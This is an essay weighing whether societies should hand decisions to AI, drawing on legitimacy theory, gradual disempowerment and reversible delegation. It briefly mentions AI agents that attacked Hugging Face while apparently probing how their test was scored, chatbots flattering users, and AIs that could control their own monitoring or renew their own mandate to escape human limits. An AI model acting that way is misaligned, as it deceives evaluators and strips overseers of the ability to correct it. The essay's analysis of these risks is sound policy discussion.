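Two out of three groups prefer medicine to nature, two prefer nature to poverty relief, and two prefer poverty relief to medicine. Whatever the AI picks, a majority would prefer something else. It could divide the money equally, but that is also a value judgement, and a group that thinks lives matter far more than forests would consider it a bad one. More intelligence does not resolve the disagreement, because nobody has made a mistake.

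How often this would happen is an open question. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In most places, people preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. The preference for the young over the old was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers playing an online game, but their answers show some shared values that Yudkowsky could build on, along with lasting disagreements that support his critics.

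He could reply that the AI should do nothing where people disagree. That works well for questions an AI doesn't need to settle, such as which religion is true, but on other questions doing nothing favours one side. If people disagree about whether animals have rights, leaving farms alone gives the farmers what they want. An AI with authority would therefore have to take sides on some disputed questions, and calling it neutral would make this harder to notice.

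### Who checks the AI's judgement

Handing decisions over to AI would depend on the human judgment it was supposed to replace, because people would have to judge which AI is wise. If they judge badly, they may get this wrong too. They tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them, and they can be more impressed by a model's moral advice than by an expert's even when it is no better.

Supporters can answer that recognising a good decision is often easier than making one. A student may be able to check a proof they could never discover, and patients choose surgeons without being able to operate. Judging by results works when they come quickly and most people agree on what a good result is. Patients, for example, can see how many of a surgeon's patients survive. But if an AI chose a policy meant to benefit people in the next century, the people who chose the AI would die before they could learn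 whether they had chosen well.

A long record of safe decisions is weaker evidence against rare disasters than it seems. If an AI has made 1,000 important decisions without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since even at that rate about one in 20 sets of 1,000 decisions would have no disasters. At 100,000 decisions a year, that rate would mean about 300 disasters a year. The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in use as in testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to learn how their test was scored, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

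Researchers could test an AI's moral judgement on questions that people have since settled. For example, they might train a model only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it could work out that slavery is wrong. Success would be impressive, but reaching a view that people hold today would not show that people should believe the model when it reaches one that nearly everyone now rejects.

### Skill and the right to decide

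Even a proven record of better decisions would not give an AI the right to make them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund made a similar argument about human experts: knowing better than others what the government should do does not give someone the right to rule. He argued that political power needs a justification that the people under it could reasonably accept, and that they can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

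John Danaher applied this to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Algocracy is rule by algorithms, in which programs structure public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. Danaher argues that a process is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Algorithms threaten both conditions more than experts do, because other experts can usually follow an expert's reasons, but there may be nobody who can follow how a complex program reached its result. The Dutch parents who could not find out why officials had selected them faced a simple version of this problem.

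Danaher considers two responses and is pessimistic about both. Societies could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would give up real benefits, and the pressure to use better tools is strong. They could instead accommodate algorithms by having people review the results or by improving people's own abilities. But reviewers can do little to check reasoning they do not understand, and in Danaher's view enhanced people might not keep up with the algorithms.

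A defender of handover could reply that people already accept decisions they do not understand. Few voters can follow a central bank's models, yet most accept its right to set interest rates because an elected parliament gave it the job. Parliament could delegate to an AI in the same way. This reply works well for a limited job with a stated target, but less well for government as a whole, because nobody would be left with the power to reverse the decision, as a parliament can with a central bank.

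Amodei also thinks legitimacy matters more than efficiency. He notes that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it decides faster and better, and he says the case against autocracy also applies to rule by AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticizes him on the same principle, arguing that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, which voters have never decided. It adds that when Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles its AI should follow, the company kept control over how to use their answers.

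Democracies do not normally vote on inventions before anyone makes them, so the lack of a vote does not by itself make Anthropic's work illegitimate. But Amodei says AI could change society more than almost any other invention, which weakens the comparison with earlier ones. He proposes letting governments block dangerous models, which would give voters some control over the later stages of development, though the companies would have chosen the direction by then.

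### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In a *New York Times* essay that the Bulgarian site Taralej translated, Ezra Klein asks whether Americans would press a button that made China vastly more powerful than the United States but made Americans richer than ever. They would have good medicine, cheap energy and little need to work, but they would no longer understand or influence much of what happened in the world. Klein thinks the optimistic vision of AI offers everyone a similar bargain, with AI in China's place, and he stresses that people could not take back control.

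The thought experiment is persuasive partly because it involves national rivalry. People in Luxembourg live well with almost no influence over world affairs, but they govern their own country and can leave their alliances. A full handover to AI would remove both protections.

A calculation shows how much being able to reverse a decision can be worth. Suppose a society considers letting an AI make a set of decisions for 100 years. If the AI is wise, each year goes 1 unit better than it would have under human decisions, and if it has a hidden fault, each year goes 3 units worse. People are 80% confident that it is wise.

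| Arrangement | Expected gain | Confidence needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent handover | 20 | 75% |
| People can end it, and notice a fault after 5 years half the time | 48.5 | 61% |
| People can end it, and always notice a fault after 5 years | 77 | 13% |

With a permanent handover, the expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If people always remove a faulty AI after five years, the possible loss falls from 300 units to 15, and even a fairly doubtful AI is worth trying. Most of this advantage depends on noticing the fault, because a right to switch the AI off is of little use to people who cannot tell that anything is wrong.

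Defenders of handover can point out that refusing it may also be irreversible, because people who keep control could start a nuclear war. This danger would justify a permanent handover only if it were urgent and no limited use of AI could reduce it. An AI good enough to govern should also be able to warn people about a coming war and suggest ways to prevent it.

A society might also vote to hand decisions over to AI. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that justified it. A permanent handover has the same defect, and it would bind people born after the vote.

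### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control without choosing to. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that people lose the influence this gives them as AI does more of the work.

| | How it depends on people now | What AI could change |
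|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages | AI does the work and increasingly trades with other AI |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes come from data centres, and machines do the work of officials and soldiers |
| Culture | People write, perform and choose what to pass on | AI produces most of what people read and watch |

Losses in one area would spread to the others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could lobby for laws that favoured machines, and AI-made media could persuade voters to accept those laws. No AI would have to rebel, and each step could look sensible to the person who took it. As EleutherAI summarises the argument, making AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

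Ball makes a similar argument about the state in *These Parchment Barriers*. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to obey them and workers to pay tax. In 2024, personal income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages, brought in about 84% of American federal revenue. A government that could raise money from data centres and enforce its laws with machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

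Oil offers a partial test because, like AI, it lets governments raise money without taxing many people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found little evidence that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The disagreement leaves room for hope that strong institutions can survive when governments depend less on their citizens. But even oil states need people as soldiers and officials, so AI could reduce that dependence further than oil has.

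The argument also challenges Amodei's distinction between tasks and government. Writing software is a task, and so are drafting a regulation, checking a tax return and ranking job applicants. If AI does all these tasks and people approve the results without reading them, people keep the formal power to govern but make few of the decisions. Anthropic said in its share filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to The Straits Times.

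Ordinary people can lose power even if AI is kept out of it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of Ball's lecture, says he was willing to consider restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It objects that this would create a monopoly run by people instead of machines. The objection is serious because a few people with obedient AI would need everyone else's cooperation as little as an AI government would.

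### Limited and reversible delegation

Machines should make some narrow decisions. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who had noticed the danger too late, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The planes collided, and 71 people died. Aviation authorities have since made clear that pilots should follow the system when its instructions conflict with a controller's.

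That system follows fixed rules and is much simpler than a language model, but it shows what makes it reasonable to delegate a decision like this. The task is small, everybody agrees on the goal, and a person has too little time to do better. Engineers can test the system on millions of simulated encounters, and regulators can change its rules. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases is easy to defend if he meant decisions like this one.

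| | Who has the final say | How people take the decision back |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, such as a bail score | An official | Ignore it |
| Limited delegation, such as collision avoidance | A machine, for one defined task | Change its rules or switch it off |
| Full handover | AI, for most high-stakes decisions | Only if the AI allows it |

An institution can keep the legal right to take a decision back from AI but lose the practical ability to do so. Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check after three months because its staff still knew how to screen applications. After ten years, it might have had nobody left who could do the work. A city that delegates a task therefore needs to keep some people practising it, for example on a random sample of cases.

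People may not recover from a wrong decision even if the institution later corrects it. The Dutch state eventually dropped its harsh repayment rule, but some families had already lost their homes. When a decision can ruin someone, an appeal needs to suspend the penalty until a person has reviewed the case.

Time limits help only while the people who set them can enforce them. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for specific emergencies, for six months at most, and for about three centuries those dictators gave up their power. In 82 BC Sulla took Rome with an army loyal to him and became dictator without a time limit. He later resigned, but Julius Caesar, who also won a civil war, had himself made dictator for life. The limit had held as long as dictators depended on citizens who expected them to obey it. A government that lets AI run its police and communications would have trouble enforcing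 an expiry date on the AI's authority.

Some decisions are therefore much riskier to delegate than others, even when the AI is good at them. An AI that designs its own successors, controls its own monitoring or decides whether to renew its own mandate can turn a limited delegation into a permanent one. Amodei says Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Outsiders currently have little way to tell how close a company is to letting its AI do this. Zvi reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated.
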